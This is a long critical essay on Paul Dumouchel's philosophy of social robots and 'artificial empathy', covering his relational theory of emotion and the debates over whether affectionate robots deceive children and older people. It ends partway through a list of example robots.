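# Paul Dumouchel on social robots and artificial empathy

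## Who Paul Dumouchel is and how he came to write about robots

Paul Dumouchel (born 1951) is a Canadian philosopher who writes about political violence, the philosophy of science, emotions and, since about 2007, social robots. Social robots, such as mechanical receptionists or artificial pets for hospital wards, are physical machines that their makers want people to treat as partners, not just tools. His main work on the subject is *Living with Robots*, which he wrote with the Italian philosopher of science Luisa Damiano.

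The book is as much about people as about machines. Dumouchel thinks emotions take shape between people as they respond to one another. He rejects the familiar view that an emotion happens inside one person, who then shows or hides it. He therefore thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a robot that acts fond of its owner has real fondness inside it, though some of his critics think this is exactly the question to ask.

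Dumouchel did most of this work at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, where he taught political philosophy and the philosophy of science. *DUMOUCHEL Paul*, his entry in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), lists him as a Ritsumeikan professor on research projects from 2007 to 2018. He has since moved back to Canada. In *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, a long interview about his career, Huby and Ervas (2025) report that he is now affiliated with the philosophy department of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) and holds a visiting position at the University of Montreal's research centre in public law.

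### Violence, scarcity and Girard

Dumouchel published his first book, *L'enfer des choses* ("The hell of things"), with the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in 1979. It is about what René Girard's ideas could contribute to economics. Girard was a French literary scholar and anthropologist who spent his career in the United States. He held that traditional societies contained their violence by turning it on a single victim, and that rituals of sacrifice grew out of this.

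The two authors wrote separate essays, and Dumouchel's was "The Ambivalence of Scarcity". In an interview with Andreas Wilmes in *René Girard and Philosophy* (Dumouchel and Wilmes, 2017), he explained that the essay addressed a gap in Girard's account of how modern societies keep the peace without the sacrifices that once did so. Girard's answer was the courts, which take revenge out of private hands. Dumouchel thought this mainly correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the conditions a society must meet before it can have courts. He looked for those conditions in the changing obligations between people, and returned to them in *The Barren Sacrifice* (French 2011, English 2015), a book on political violence and genocide. There he argues that market exchange replaces the older duties people owed one another and almost makes indifference a virtue.

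With Dupuy he also helped to found CREA, a research centre in applied epistemology at the École Polytechnique in Paris. They worked there on political philosophy and self-organising systems, in which order arises from the interaction of many parts without anyone directing it. Dumouchel did not yet have a doctorate, and he returned to Canada to write one on Thomas Hobbes, whom he counts among the few philosophers to have faced violence as a basic problem of human societies. Then he won a postdoctoral award that left him seven months to finish the degree, so he expanded a long conference paper he had already written on the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper, and took his doctorate in the philosophy of science. His curriculum vitae on the University of Innsbruck's page *Paul Dumouchel*, from the early 2000s, shows him teaching political philosophy and the philosophy of science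 at UQAM and serving as president of the Canadian Philosophical Association.

Dumouchel took from Girard a way of setting up problems more than a doctrine about sacrifice. Girard's mimetic theory starts from the claim that people copy one another's desires. I want a thing partly because you want it, so my desire is not simply my own, and we may become rivals for it. The harder each rival tries to stand apart from the other, the more alike they become. If people work this way, a theory of society has to start with relations and ask how distinct individuals come out of them, rather than start with self-contained individuals and ask how they combine. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that he values this reversal above Girard's particular theses. He answers the complaint that the theory explains everything, and so explains nothing, with a comparison to gravity, which no builder can ignore but which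 does not account for every feature of a house. For him, how much imitation matters in a given case is an empirical question.

He applied the same reversal to feelings in *Émotions: Essai sur le corps et le social*, which some bibliographies date to 1995 and the Innsbruck one to 1999. In it he argues that emotional life is produced jointly by several people rather than belonging to one, a view he held a decade before he took any interest in machines.

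### How "artificial empathy" began

Damiano was finishing her doctorate when she applied for a postdoctoral fellowship in Kyoto to work with Dumouchel on empathy. Postdoctoral researchers in Japan could then apply for large government grants if their supervising professor took formal responsibility and the grant topic differed a little from the fellowship topic. Around 2007, Dumouchel had just noticed that roboticists were building faces that mimic human expressions, so he and Damiano submitted a proposal combining robots and empathy. They coined the term "artificial empathy" for it, thinking the name might appeal to the Japanese government, which funded the work. For nearly two years, they visited robotics laboratories across Japan almost every month.

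Damiano and Dumouchel kept a research diary on the website of the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, and a text from the early days of the project is still there. Their method was to go to the laboratory, try out the machines, and ask the builders what they were doing and what they expected to come of it. They set themselves three questions. Do engineers who build emotional machines simulate emotion or create it? Are emotion and empathy human traits that a machine can only imitate, or do they appear in the interaction itself? At what point, if any, does an imitation become the real thing? The Fondazione Bassetti also reported on a workshop on technology and empathy in health care that they helped to organise in Kyoto in January 2009. One of the speakers was the roboticist Maja Matarić, a pioneer of robots for therapy.

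On these visits, Dumouchel learned how different real robots were from those in films and press reports. The machines broke down constantly, and a researcher might say of one during a demonstration, "It doesn't want to work today." He was most struck by how the roboticists' theories conflicted with their designs. They believed that people would accept a robot only if they could form some emotional relationship with it, and they designed for that. But they explained their designs by citing standard psychological theories, which treat an emotion as one individual's private state. Dumouchel told them that these theories contradicted what they were building. By his account, they did not much mind, because they cited the theories to give their papers respectable references and cared about whether the machine worked.

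This is a good observation about engineers, but it is limited as evidence about emotion. Dumouchel was recalling the visits more than fifteen years later, and he named neither the laboratories nor the theories. He had also published his own view before the visits. And if designers can ignore the psychology they cite, that shows only that it had little influence on the design, and it could still be true of people.

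The meaning of "artificial empathy" has shifted since the grant application. In 2017 the publisher's summary of the book described roboticists programming artificial empathy into their creations. By 2025 Dumouchel was telling Huby and Ervas that he and Damiano use the term for a process of research into how people relate to robots, not for a characteristic of the robot.

### *Living with Robots*

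Éditions du Seuil published the book in Paris in 2016 as *Vivre avec les robots: Essai sur l'empathie artificielle*. Harvard University Press published Malcolm DeBevoise's English translation in November 2017, and an Italian edition, *Vivere con i robot*, followed in 2019.

*Living with Robots* (Dumouchel and Damiano, 2017) has an introduction and five chapters. "The Substitute" describes the sort of robot they have in mind, and "Animals, Machines, Cyborgs, and the Taxi" discusses theories of mind. The third and longest chapter, "Mind, Emotions, and Artificial Empathy", reviews existing attempts to give robots emotions, whether by modelling inner mechanisms or by getting the outward expression right, and argues that the division between inner and outer does not hold in practice. "The Other Otherwise" presents their alternative, which treats emotion as coordination between agents. The last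 chapter, "From Moral and Lethal Machines to Synthetic Ethics", connects Dumouchel's older work on violence with his newer work on machines. It moves from military robots to a proposal for studying ethical questions case by case, as social robots develop. Military robots appear in a book about companions because Dumouchel regards war as a basic social activity, and therefore considers them social robots of a kind.

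The main claim is that builders of social robots, whatever theory they cite, are in practice giving up the idea that emotions are separate, private, inner experiences. Their robots make more sense if emotion is a continuous process in which two parties adjust to each other in real time. Dumouchel and Damiano extend the claim from emotion to mind in general, which they place in the relations between agents, not inside any one of them. They add that there is no universal human nature for a robot to copy, so a good social robot has to attend to the particular person in front of it.

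They call a robot that could do this a *substitute*. The word is closer to "stand-in" than to "replacement", because a substitute can take a person's place in a social role without being a copy of a person. DeLancey (2018), in *Living with Robots*, a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, briefly lists the features required, and Baron, in *Living with Robots by Paul Dumouchel & Luisa Damiano*, a 2019 review for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, adds examples.

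- **No single purpose.** A coffee maker has one job. A substitute has to be general enough to deal with whatever a social encounter brings.
- **Presence.** People are meant to see the robot and interact with it, whereas a toaster drops out of attention as soon as it works. Presence here is bodily, so a voice from a speaker does not qualify.
- **Some autonomy.** The robot must adapt when someone interrupts its work or behaves oddly. Without that it would soon fall out of step with the people around it.
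- **Some authority.** A receptionist has to be able to ask a visitor to wait, and a child-minder to tell a child to stop. If the child hears only a recording that a sensor has set off, the order shrinks to a suggestion.

Authority is the criterion most at odds with ordinary ideas of a robot, and Baron remarks that it will unnerve anyone who likes robots obedient. Generality has also proved awkward, because freedom from any fixed function is evidently not enough to make a machine a social partner. The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata, who once said that he wanted to make a robot with no purpose, created Paro, a robotic baby seal that hospitals and care homes use much like a therapy dog. Dumouchel admires Shibata but told Huby and Ervas that Paro may have gone too far in that direction and is almost a "glorified teddy bear".

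Dumouchel and Damiano also use the idea of the substitute to reply to older stories about robots. Gilbert, Heritier and Vignon (2022), in *Le grand entretien avec Paul Dumouchel*, introduce an interview with him by quoting the book's opening pages on the subject. The robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play introduced the word, are a labouring class whose masters regard them as another species, human only in appearance. In *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, the enemy is the technical system as a whole, more than any robot, and it came into being by itself without anyone deciding to create it. Dumouchel and Damiano find in such stories a fear of alienation and lost identity. They contrast this with Japanese culture, where robots stand for the triumph of individuality and a social robot is a particular character that one meets. They write that substitutes can still be rivals as well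 as allies, just as other people can, and will inevitably be both. This is very close to Girard's view that rivalry grows out of likeness.

### How reviewers received it

Reviewers mostly liked the book's range and had doubts about its philosophy of mind. *Living with Robots, Essay about Artificial Empathy* (Paré, 2016), a review of the French edition in *Intellectica*, presented the book as an introduction to the co-evolution of humans and robots, which would produce new forms of social life. The publisher's page for Dumouchel and Damiano's book carries further praise from Paré and from Shibata, though Shibata is hardly a disinterested reader, since his robot Paro is one of the book's chief examples.

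In *Living with Robots, by Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, Gilbey (2018) called the book serious scholarship and enjoyed its range of figures, from Kant to the science-fiction writer Algis Budrys. Gilbey worried that if a handful of global companies supply our companion machines, they may also decide whom the machines are loyal to. This is a gap in the account of the substitute, whose four criteria concern the robot and the people it meets, not its manufacturer. Dumouchel has since written and spoken about the power of such companies, but mainly in connection with online AI systems.

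Baron thought the authors had offered a new way of thinking about the mind but had not shown that anyone must adopt it. They argue that even Descartes's mind was never purely internal, because his doubts required him to imagine a deceiving demon, and hence a world outside himself. Baron answers that the thought experiment needs only the possibility of such a world, which does not show that the mind extends beyond the head. He is also unpersuaded by their argument from engineering. Robot builders may have to think about whole networks of interaction, but those networks could still arise from separate beings who each think and feel. Baron seems right on both points, and the second is more damaging because the book relies so heavily on what roboticists do.

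*Living with Robots, by Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano*, a friendly review in The Philosophers' Magazine, praised the book's wealth of experimental detail and its comparison between cultures. The reviewer also asked why a misreading of Descartes had taken such hold in the West, and wanted more on the philosophy behind Japanese ideas of robots. Leonardo's *Review of Living with Robots* was the harshest. Its author accepted the basic thesis but found the chapters on the mind a slog and would have preferred more on autonomous weapons. Bianchini and Datteri (2020), in *Lettura critica di P. Dumouchel e L. Damiano, Vivere con i robot*, pointed out that the book deals mainly with emotional robots, which are only one part of social robotics. DeLancey rejected the book's account of emotion outright, arguing that people can be frightened, delighted or angry when alone.

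## Whether an emotion belongs to one agent or arises between agents

Most people think of an emotion as something that happens inside one person. A father hears that his daughter is safe and feels relief. Whether or not he laughs, on this view the relief is the emotion and a laugh is only a sign of it.

Dumouchel traces the inner-mind model of emotion to Descartes in his part of a joint paper, Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*. For Descartes, he writes, the body produces an emotion and the mind perceives it directly, so the emotion is always genuine for the person who has it. Its expression is a separate, public event. A person can hold the expression back, or put it on without feeling anything, and others have to infer from it what the person feels.

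DeLancey, the reviewer who rejected the book's account of emotion, defends a version of the model that needs only a brain, not Descartes's immaterial soul. In his version, an emotion depends on rich events within one organism, and no good explanation of it can leave them out. These events can be fast and unconscious, and they may have evolved partly for social purposes. His account easily explains emotions that people feel alone, hide or fake. It also explains how emotions help people deal with one another. DeLancey imagines watching Tom, who is angry, and Steve, who is happy, when each is alone and unaware of being watched. An observer would approach the two men differently, which would make sense only because each already has his emotion before he meets anybody.

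### Emotion as coordination

Dumouchel first set out his alternative in *Émotions*. Mark Anspach reviewed the book in the COV&R Bulletin (1996), the newsletter of a society devoted to Girard's ideas, and describes how its first chapter sets Hobbes against Descartes. For Hobbes, to identify a passion is to judge a social relationship. I attribute an act of revenge to righteous indignation if I approve of it and to cruelty if I don't. Dumouchel extends this to how people identify their own feelings. I may feel something intensely and still not know whether it is fear or remorse, because that depends on my past and present relations with other people, not on the sensation.

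In Dumouchel's account, expression comes first. People constantly show feeling through posture, gesture and tone of voice, mostly without meaning to or noticing. These signs act directly on other people, who don't have to decode them as reports of a finished inner state. Say I come into a meeting tense. You stiffen slightly and I become curt, or you make a joke and I relax. Without deciding anything, we have each become more ready to help the other or to pick a fight.

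Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, call this affective coordination and define it as the process through which people jointly determine how they intend to act and what attitude they take towards each other. They contrast it with coordination in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. A game theorist usually starts with players who already have preferences and asks how they can reach an outcome that suits them. Damiano and Dumouchel think this skips the question of whom one wants to play with at all. Affective coordination settles that question, so it comes before cooperation and conflict. They add that the process cannot be intentional, because if I needed an intention towards you to form my intention towards you, I would need another before that, and so on without end.

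An emotion, then, is a moment that stands out in this continuous process. It may stand out because two people have reached a stable point, because things have suddenly reversed, or because one of them still cannot tell what the other intends. Herman Melville's novella *Benito Cereno*, which Dumouchel discusses in *Émotions* and Gilbert and colleagues retell, is a good example of lasting uncertainty. An American captain, Amasa Delano, goes to help a Spanish slave ship whose captain behaves oddly. Delano passes through fear, hope and relief too quickly for any of them to settle, and feels a nameless unease throughout. He learns only as he leaves that the enslaved people have taken the ship and are holding the Spaniard hostage. Dumouchel attributes the unease to Delano's inability to decide what situation he is in and what position to take. But the story also supports the inner-mind model, since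 the Spanish captain has presumably been afraid all along and has been hiding it.

Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that an emotion is a relational property, like being taller than someone. John's being taller than Louise is a fact about him, but he could not have this property independently of other people. The comparison supports their view poorly, because John is taller only by virtue of the heights that he and Louise would each have alone. An inner-mind theorist could say the same of Tom's anger. Debt would have been a better example, because nothing about a debtor's body makes him owe money, and he still owes it when he is alone.

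Dumouchel gave Huby and Ervas a simpler example in 2025. Whether I like you depends partly on whether you like me, and vice versa, especially when we have just met. Neither comes first, so nothing we bring to the meeting settles the matter, which he calls "undecidable". In a simplified case, each of us will warm to the other only if the other seems warm. We could end up friends or stay cool. Both outcomes are stable, and a stray smile early on may determine which we get.

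Dumouchel's account of emotion resembles Girard's theory that people copy one another's desires, but Dumouchel says emotions involve more than imitation because they can be asymmetrical. Real liking also depends on other things, and I may like someone who does not like me. If feelings spread only by copying, the two of us would end up feeling the same. Similarly, one person's anger can provoke either anger or fear in another. Anspach thought this was one of the book's main contributions because it suggested a possible way to base mimetic theory on a more general psychology.

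The example is convincing evidence of mutual influence, but it does not show that an emotion lies between people. Two people under one blanket warm each other, yet each has his own temperature. DeLancey could accept everything Dumouchel says about liking and still hold that it consists of two states in two brains, each affecting the other. Dumouchel needs a stronger claim, that your response helps determine *which* emotion I have, rather than merely helping to cause it. He makes this claim in *Émotions*, where, according to Anspach, he holds that the other person's response establishes what an emotion means, and only afterwards. In 2025 he went further and told Huby and Ervas that emotions as psychologists usually define them, as states with a beginning and an end, do not truly exist. He said there are only continuous dispositions, which people label according to their culture and experience,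 and gave the example of the word "upset", which people use for anything from anger to sadness.

### Solitude, pretence and recognition

People also have emotions when nobody is around to respond, which is a problem for this stronger claim. DeLancey mentions being terrified by a flood, delighted by a shiny rock on a beach and angry at a cow that tramples his flowers, and he complains that *Living with Robots* never addresses the problem.

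Dumouchel had taken it up two decades earlier. In *Émotions*, by Anspach's account, he accepts that a broken Coke machine or a sunny day can set off an emotion. He thinks emotions are social because people express them in ways that others are sensitive to, and he ends the book with aesthetic feeling, which a person can have listening to music alone. Damiano and Dumouchel repeat in 2020 that another person need not be the cause or the target of an emotion. This answers the case of the cow, since the anger does not have to be about a person. It works less well for someone alone in a flood. Nobody responds to his terror, yet the theory holds that the response is what makes it terror rather than something else. They could say that he carries his past relations with him, as a debtor carries a debt, but it is hard to see what those relations add to his fear of the water.

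They also have a more drastic reply, which is to accept that some of the things people call emotions will not count as emotions on their definition. They say everyday talk about emotion is no more likely to match the science than everyday ideas about physics are. Scientists do redefine words in this way, and sometimes they are right to, but a definition that might exclude terror in a flood has to be very useful in other cases to be worth adopting.

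Pretence is another difficulty for the view that emotions arise between agents. In their 2017 book, Dumouchel and Damiano ask why the internal side of an emotion should be true and the external side false, and remark that nobody seems ever to have asked this. DeLancey finds the remark astonishing, because literature is full of smiling villains and we pay some people to feign emotions.

Damiano and Dumouchel's best reply is a phrase from Dumouchel's earlier work with the philosopher Don Ross, "sincerity is consistency". It comes from a debate with the economist Robert Frank, who held that emotions keep people to threats and promises they might otherwise go back on. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) rejected the game theory behind Frank's view but kept a narrower claim, that emotions can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance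 game, everyone does best by cooperating, provided the others cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the others do. Damiano and Dumouchel apply the idea of consistency to emotion in general. On their view, an expression is sincere if the other person can reliably predict from it how the relationship will go.

DeLancey's view is closer to Damiano and Dumouchel's than he seems to think. He writes that we know an emotion is fake because its outward appearance does not fit what the person feels or what the person does at most other times. The second criterion is a consistency test. The two sides would disagree about a confidence trickster who keeps up an affectionate manner for years and dies before anyone finds out. DeLancey would call the affection false from the start, whereas by the consistency test it seems to have been sincere. Damiano and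 Dumouchel do not discuss such a case, and I suspect most readers would side with DeLancey.

DeLancey also argues that emotional exchange depends on recognition. If Tom is angry and Steve, seeing this, is afraid, then on DeLancey's view Steve must first have recognised the anger. Dumouchel and Damiano deny this in the book. They write that a person can meet anger with fear, shame, anger or laughter, and that none of these is a false answer. DeLancey calls that misdirection. Steve's fear may be neither true nor false, he argues, but Steve is afraid because he has registered, perhaps unconsciously, that Tom is angry, and he can be right or wrong about that. In the 2018 paper Dumouchel says that expressions trigger emotional reactions immediately, without the complex interpretation that philosophers and psychologists postulate. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Steve reasons his way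 to Tom's state of mind, but it does not apply to the fast, unconscious recognition that DeLancey defends. The later papers contain no answer to him on this.

Dumouchel and Damiano also have no answer to DeLancey's objection about mirror neurons. These are brain cells that fire both when a person expresses an emotion and when that person sees someone else express it, and Dumouchel and Damiano cite them as support for a direct link between people. DeLancey points out that this description already assigns the emotion to the person being observed, while the second person recognises it and reacts. In 2018 Dumouchel still wrote that their discovery had lent support to his view of emotion. The 2020 paper makes its case without them, which is probably wise. Mirror neurons suit a theory in which people copy each other's feelings, but Dumouchel's theory has to allow anger to produce fear as well as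 more anger.

### Robots in the loop

In a 2015 paper with Hagen Lehmann, *Towards Human–Robot Affective Co-evolution*, Dumouchel and Damiano had already argued that roboticists were moving towards a relational view of emotion. Their main evidence was a kind of design called the affective loop.

Some roboticists try to give a robot an internal model of human or animal emotion, which is extremely hard. Others build robots that only display emotion, and people find these unconvincing. Designers of an affective loop focus on the exchange between robot and person. The robot detects a person's expression and responds with one that fits, the person reacts, and the robot adjusts again, so that the person gradually becomes more involved. The most advanced of these robots have internal mechanisms for generating emotion, but the engineers model them only loosely on animals or invent them. The robot's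 smile only has to affect the person and keep the exchange going, even if it reports no happiness that was there before. Dumouchel thinks human expression works this way too.

This is why Damiano and Dumouchel replace the question "Can robots have emotions?" with "Can robots affectively coordinate with humans?" Their answer to the old question is "probably not" if having an emotion means having a private inner event, but they think the question takes that definition for granted. Researchers can investigate the new question by testing particular robots in particular settings, and asking it does not lead directly to the charge that every affectionate robot is a fraud.

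They count many social robots as limited but real emotional partners. They distinguish two ways an artificial system can be a good model of a natural one, by behaving like it or by working like it. Paro, the robotic seal, shows some emotional behaviour but has nothing like an animal's emotional machinery, so on the view that emotions belong to an inner mind, it is a pure imitation. They think the machinery that matters is the back-and-forth of expression, which many social robots partly reproduce.

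The two verdicts concern the same robot and differ only in their theory of emotion. The success of affective loops is therefore weak evidence that emotion arises between agents, because one must already accept that theory to count a loop as shared emotion and not just good design. The claim that the process is mutual also has a gap. Damiano and Dumouchel write that these exchanges change the user's readiness to act, but only "sometimes" the robot's, depending on the machine. If only the human changes, the exchange is hard to call coordination.

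Dumouchel's own remarks to Gilbert and colleagues in 2022 widen this gap. He said that a person's emotional state changes as soon as another agent turns its attention to them. He also said that a robot has no gaze, properly speaking, and no interests of its own. People feel that it is watching them because its makers gave it eyes or a head that turns. If so, a robot lacks the attention that starts the process between people. He could answer that the impression of attention is enough, but then the emotion would come mostly from the human.

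DeLancey's last objection is about stuffed toys. Dumouchel and Damiano write in the book that life with emotional robots will be more or less like our relationships with pets, or a child's with a stuffed animal. DeLancey takes this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, arguing that we owe a dog some moral respect because it can have emotions. If having an emotion only means being part of an emotional relation, then a stuffed toy can have emotions too, and we also owe it respect.

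Damiano and Dumouchel partly answer this in their 2020 paper, where they now class stuffed toys with comfort food as "emotional regulators" and say that social robots can do more because they take part in the exchange. This distinction is sensible, but it means backing away from the comparison in the book. It also leaves open what people owe to a robot that does respond, a question on which Damiano and Dumouchel have no settled answer. Their 2018 paper treats a social robot as an agent that a user can violate, whereas in 2025 Dumouchel called discussions of robot rights meaningless.

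### What "artificial empathy" names

In *Artificial Empathy*, their summary of the book for the Social Trends Institute, Dumouchel and Damiano use "artificial empathy" both for something that engineers build and for a way of studying people. They introduce the term for the effort to build robots that interact with people through emotional exchange. They add that every such robot expresses hypotheses about human feeling and social life, so placing one among people is an experiment that tests those hypotheses.

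By 2025 Dumouchel was using the term "artificial empathy" only for the research. Engineers can program a robot to simulate empathy, he told Huby and Ervas, but the robot does not experience it, does not get angry and has no conflicting emotions. He doubts that even human empathy is a separate state, because a parent who feels for a hurt child will also be angry with whoever hurt the child. In a reference entry on the subject, Damiano still defines artificial empathy as the capacity of artificial agents to interact emotionally in ways that people interpret as empathic.

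In the same interview, Dumouchel said flatly that robots do not have emotions, which fits poorly with his theory. If no agent has an emotion by itself, then people do not have emotions in that sense either, yet he was contrasting robots with people. Perhaps he was just speaking plainly to an interviewer. But when he says that robots merely simulate empathy and never get angry, he sounds much like DeLancey.

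Researchers who build empathic machines still mostly work with the inner-mind model. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, review work since the early 1990s on robots and on animated characters that converse with people. They divide empathy into an automatic matching of another's emotion and a more deliberate understanding of it. In the standard design they describe, the machine detects signs of a person's emotion, a controller processes them, and the machine expresses a response, so recognition comes first, as DeLancey says it must. Lim and Yalçin also ask whether a robot could ever truly feel, a question Damiano and Dumouchel wanted to drop. Lim has built a basic robot with an artificial insula, named after a brain region that links bodily states to feelings, on the idea that a low battery might be something like hunger. Some philosophers also still use the inner-mind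 model. Tumminelli (2025), in *Human Empathy in the Face of Affective Robotics*, starts from the human experience of empathy as Edith Stein and Max Scheler analysed it in the early twentieth century.

Some results in Lim and Yalçin's review fit Dumouchel's account better than the usual designs do. In one study, people who played a game against an animated character called MAX were most irritated when it showed no emotion. Their negative feelings eased when it answered their frustration with a calming gesture, but they found it odd when MAX cheered because they had won. Sharing the players' joy did not suit MAX's role as their opponent, as Dumouchel would expect if emotional exchange is more than imitation.

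## Whether robots that invite affection deceive their users

The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle has argued for years that a robot that seems to care about people deceives them. In *The Assault on Empathy*, a Behavioral Scientist essay adapted from her 2015 book, she accepts that a machine that simulates thought may really think, but not that one that simulates feeling really feels, writing that "simulated love is never love". She holds that empathy comes from having lived a human life. A program has never had parents or needed anyone to keep it warm, and it does not fear illness or death. Turkle has been present when older people told a robot what it was like to lose a child. She writes that roboticists celebrate such moments and forget that "no one is listening".

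Turkle also fears that people will come to settle for this. In *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* (2018), she recalls a 16-year-old girl who liked the idea of a computer companion mainly because people had disappointed her. This worry doesn't depend on deception, since the girl knew her companion would be a computer.

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, worry most about young children. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, they accept robots as toys, in therapy and in the classroom, but object to leaving children in the regular or near-exclusive care of a robot. In a customer review of a Hello Kitty robot that they quote but could not verify, a parent is delighted that a son no longer asks to go to the park. A child who speaks for a teddy bear controls the game and knows that it is a game, but a robot keeps acting when the child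 is alone with it, so the child may take the relationship for a real one. The Sharkeys fear that designers will exploit children's natural anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat non-human things as if they had human traits, feelings or intentions.

Some philosophers reply that nobody intends to deceive users, since the makers of Paro, the robotic seal, never meant anyone to take it for a live animal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, answer that people can be deceived even if nobody meant to deceive them. Their best example is the ordinary baby doll that carers give to people with dementia. The manufacturer meant it as a toy, but some patients believe it is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own beds for it. The Sharkeys think that whether such deception is wrong depends on how it affects people. They accept that Paro can improve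 its users' well-being, but fear that families will visit less once a robot seems to meet an old person's need for company.

The Sharkeys admit that there is little clear evidence of long-term harm to children, because no ethics committee would let researchers limit children to robot companions. They rely instead on evidence from Romanian orphanages and from Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys with artificial mothers. The orphans and the monkeys lost almost all normal care, so the comparison fits a robot that replaces parents much better than one that a child plays with for an hour. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with many of the Sharkeys' points but thought they had exaggerated the threat.

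### The temperamental jigsaw

Damiano and Dumouchel replied to Turkle and the Sharkeys in their 2018 paper. They planned it together, but according to a statement at the end, Damiano was responsible for the final form of the part setting out Turkle's charge, and Dumouchel for that of the reply. He thinks the critics misunderstand anthropomorphism by treating it as a belief, and a false one.

Suppose you borrow a friend's jigsaw, and as he hands it over he says, "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!" He is warning you, and you would misunderstand him if you thought he believed the saw had moods. "Be careful!" by itself might mean that he is worried about his saw. From the rest of the remark, you learn that your own work is at risk and that you should treat the tool gently. Dumouchel argues that a list of the saw's faults could not replace the remark, because a list only describes, and the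 longer it is, the more it prescribes what you do. By making the remark instead, your friend shows that he trusts you to find out for yourself when to take care.

Dumouchel overstates this a little, since the literal sentence "It jams without warning, so go gently" serves nearly the same purpose. But he is right that people can talk about a machine's moods without believing it has any.

He then asks why people talk this way. While a car works, its driver explains what it does in terms of her own purposes. When it breaks down, she has to look for an explanation in the car itself, and she may say, "It does it on purpose!" She doesn't think the car hates her, but she can no longer simply use it. She has to deal with it, and she is most familiar with dealing with other people. For Dumouchel, anthropomorphism marks this change. A person recognises that she faces an agent, in the thin sense of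 something that partly determines its own behaviour, and that she will have to coordinate with it. He adds that very young infants can coordinate with others without attributing beliefs to them. He concludes that engineers can build robots that invite anthropomorphism without requiring anyone to believe anything false.

### People who do believe it

A robot may produce false beliefs even if it does not require them. Dumouchel grants that anthropomorphism will often lead people to form beliefs about a thing's mental states, and that these may be false. His jigsaw example works because both friends know what a jigsaw is and do not take the remark about it literally. The Sharkeys worry about people who would, such as a two-year-old or a patient with dementia.

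Sharkey and Sharkey describe an experiment in which Peter Kahn and colleagues gave preschool children a stuffed dog and AIBO, Sony's robotic dog. About a quarter of the children spoke of AIBO as alive and around two-thirds credited it with mental states, but they answered in much the same way about the stuffed dog. Yet in 2,360 coded interactions, they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They were also warier of AIBO and more inclined to act as if it could respond. The Sharkeys conclude that the children treated the robot more like a living creature. The result fits Dumouchel's view at least as well, because the children treated the two toys differently while saying much the same things about them. Some may still have held false beliefs about AIBO, since nobody can tell from the answers how many of those who credited it with a mind were pretending.

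Some of these beliefs might be true under Dumouchel's theory of emotion. If affection lies in how two parties respond to each other, a child who thinks a robot is fond of her could be right in a limited sense. But she may also think it will keep her secrets, even though it is passing them to a company, or her parents may think it can tell when a child with scissors is in danger. The Sharkeys warn about both of these beliefs, which are mistaken under any theory of emotion.

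Turkle also answers the example of the car. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her as saying that a program's use of "I" is always a deception, whereas people who name their cars are projecting personhood onto a thing. Turkle was talking about chatbots, but the point applies to any robot that speaks. A talking robot's makers give it the words "I missed you", whereas the friend who calls the jigsaw "temperamental" supplies that word himself or herself.

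Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish humanlikeness, which designers put into a robot, from anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret it. If a robot backs away from someone who approaches, one observer may think it frightened and another may think it polite. Dumouchel shows that people who interpret robots in these ways need not be foolish. But the charge of deception is mainly against the designers, and his argument does not answer most of it.

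In *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) studied whether beliefs about machines affect how people treat them. They recruited 519 people online. Each participant saw a picture of a home robot's face and read that the manufacturer wanted the owner to reset the robot because it had a fault that might make it dangerous. In the scenario, the reset would erase the robot's memories, and the robot pleaded with the owner not to do it. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to deactivate the robot and how uncomfortable they would feel. They also filled in questionnaires, including one that measured anthropomorphism by asking, for example, to what extent they thought the ocean was conscious.

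People who anthropomorphised more were less willing to deactivate the robot, by about a third of a point for each point on the ten-point questionnaire. This effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. More empathetic people expected to feel worse about deactivating it but were not clearly less willing. The robot's face, which ranged from fully human to plainly mechanical, made no clear difference to the decision. The published totals imply an average willingness of about 8.4 out of 10 and an average discomfort of just under 4, so most people would have reset the robot despite its pleas.

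The questionnaire measures anthropomorphism as a set of beliefs, a view Dumouchel rejects, but its scores still predicted people's choices slightly. However, the participants were imagining a robot they knew only from a still picture and a page of text. People who have lived with a real one for a year might choose differently.

### Robots as a way to study people

Damiano and Dumouchel also defend social robots for what they can teach people about themselves. The idea comes from the synthetic method, in which researchers study a natural capacity by building something that shows it. To test a hypothesis about the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour, a researcher builds that mechanism into a robot and compares the robot with the animal. If they behave alike, the hypothesis is plausible, and if they don't, the researcher rejects it.

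In her part of the 2018 paper, Damiano extends this to what she calls synthetic anthropology. Scientists have long compared people with other species to find out what is distinctive about us, and they can now also use robots, whose abilities engineers can change. She arranges existing social robots in a triangle, with a different type at each corner.

- **Paro** looks like a real animal but has little social ability.
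- **Jibo**, a talking robot for the home, does not look like a person, but people respond to it socially because of how it behaves.
- **Affetto**, a robot modelled on a child, has both a human appearance and advanced social abilities.

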